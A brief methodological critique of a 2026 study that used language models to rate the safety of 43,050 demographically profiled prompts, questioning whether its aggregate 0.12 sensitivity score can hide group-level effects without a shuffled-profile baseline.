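Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) used language models as raters in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* They built 43,050 prompts, each with a profile of gender, race, age and education, and had three older models judge how safe the prompts were. They summarize the profiles' influence in a single "demographic sensitivity" score of 0.12, which they call low. Because this score combines all groups, it could hide a large effect on one of them. An auditor would also need to know what score shuffled profiles produce to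 judge whether 0.12 is low.
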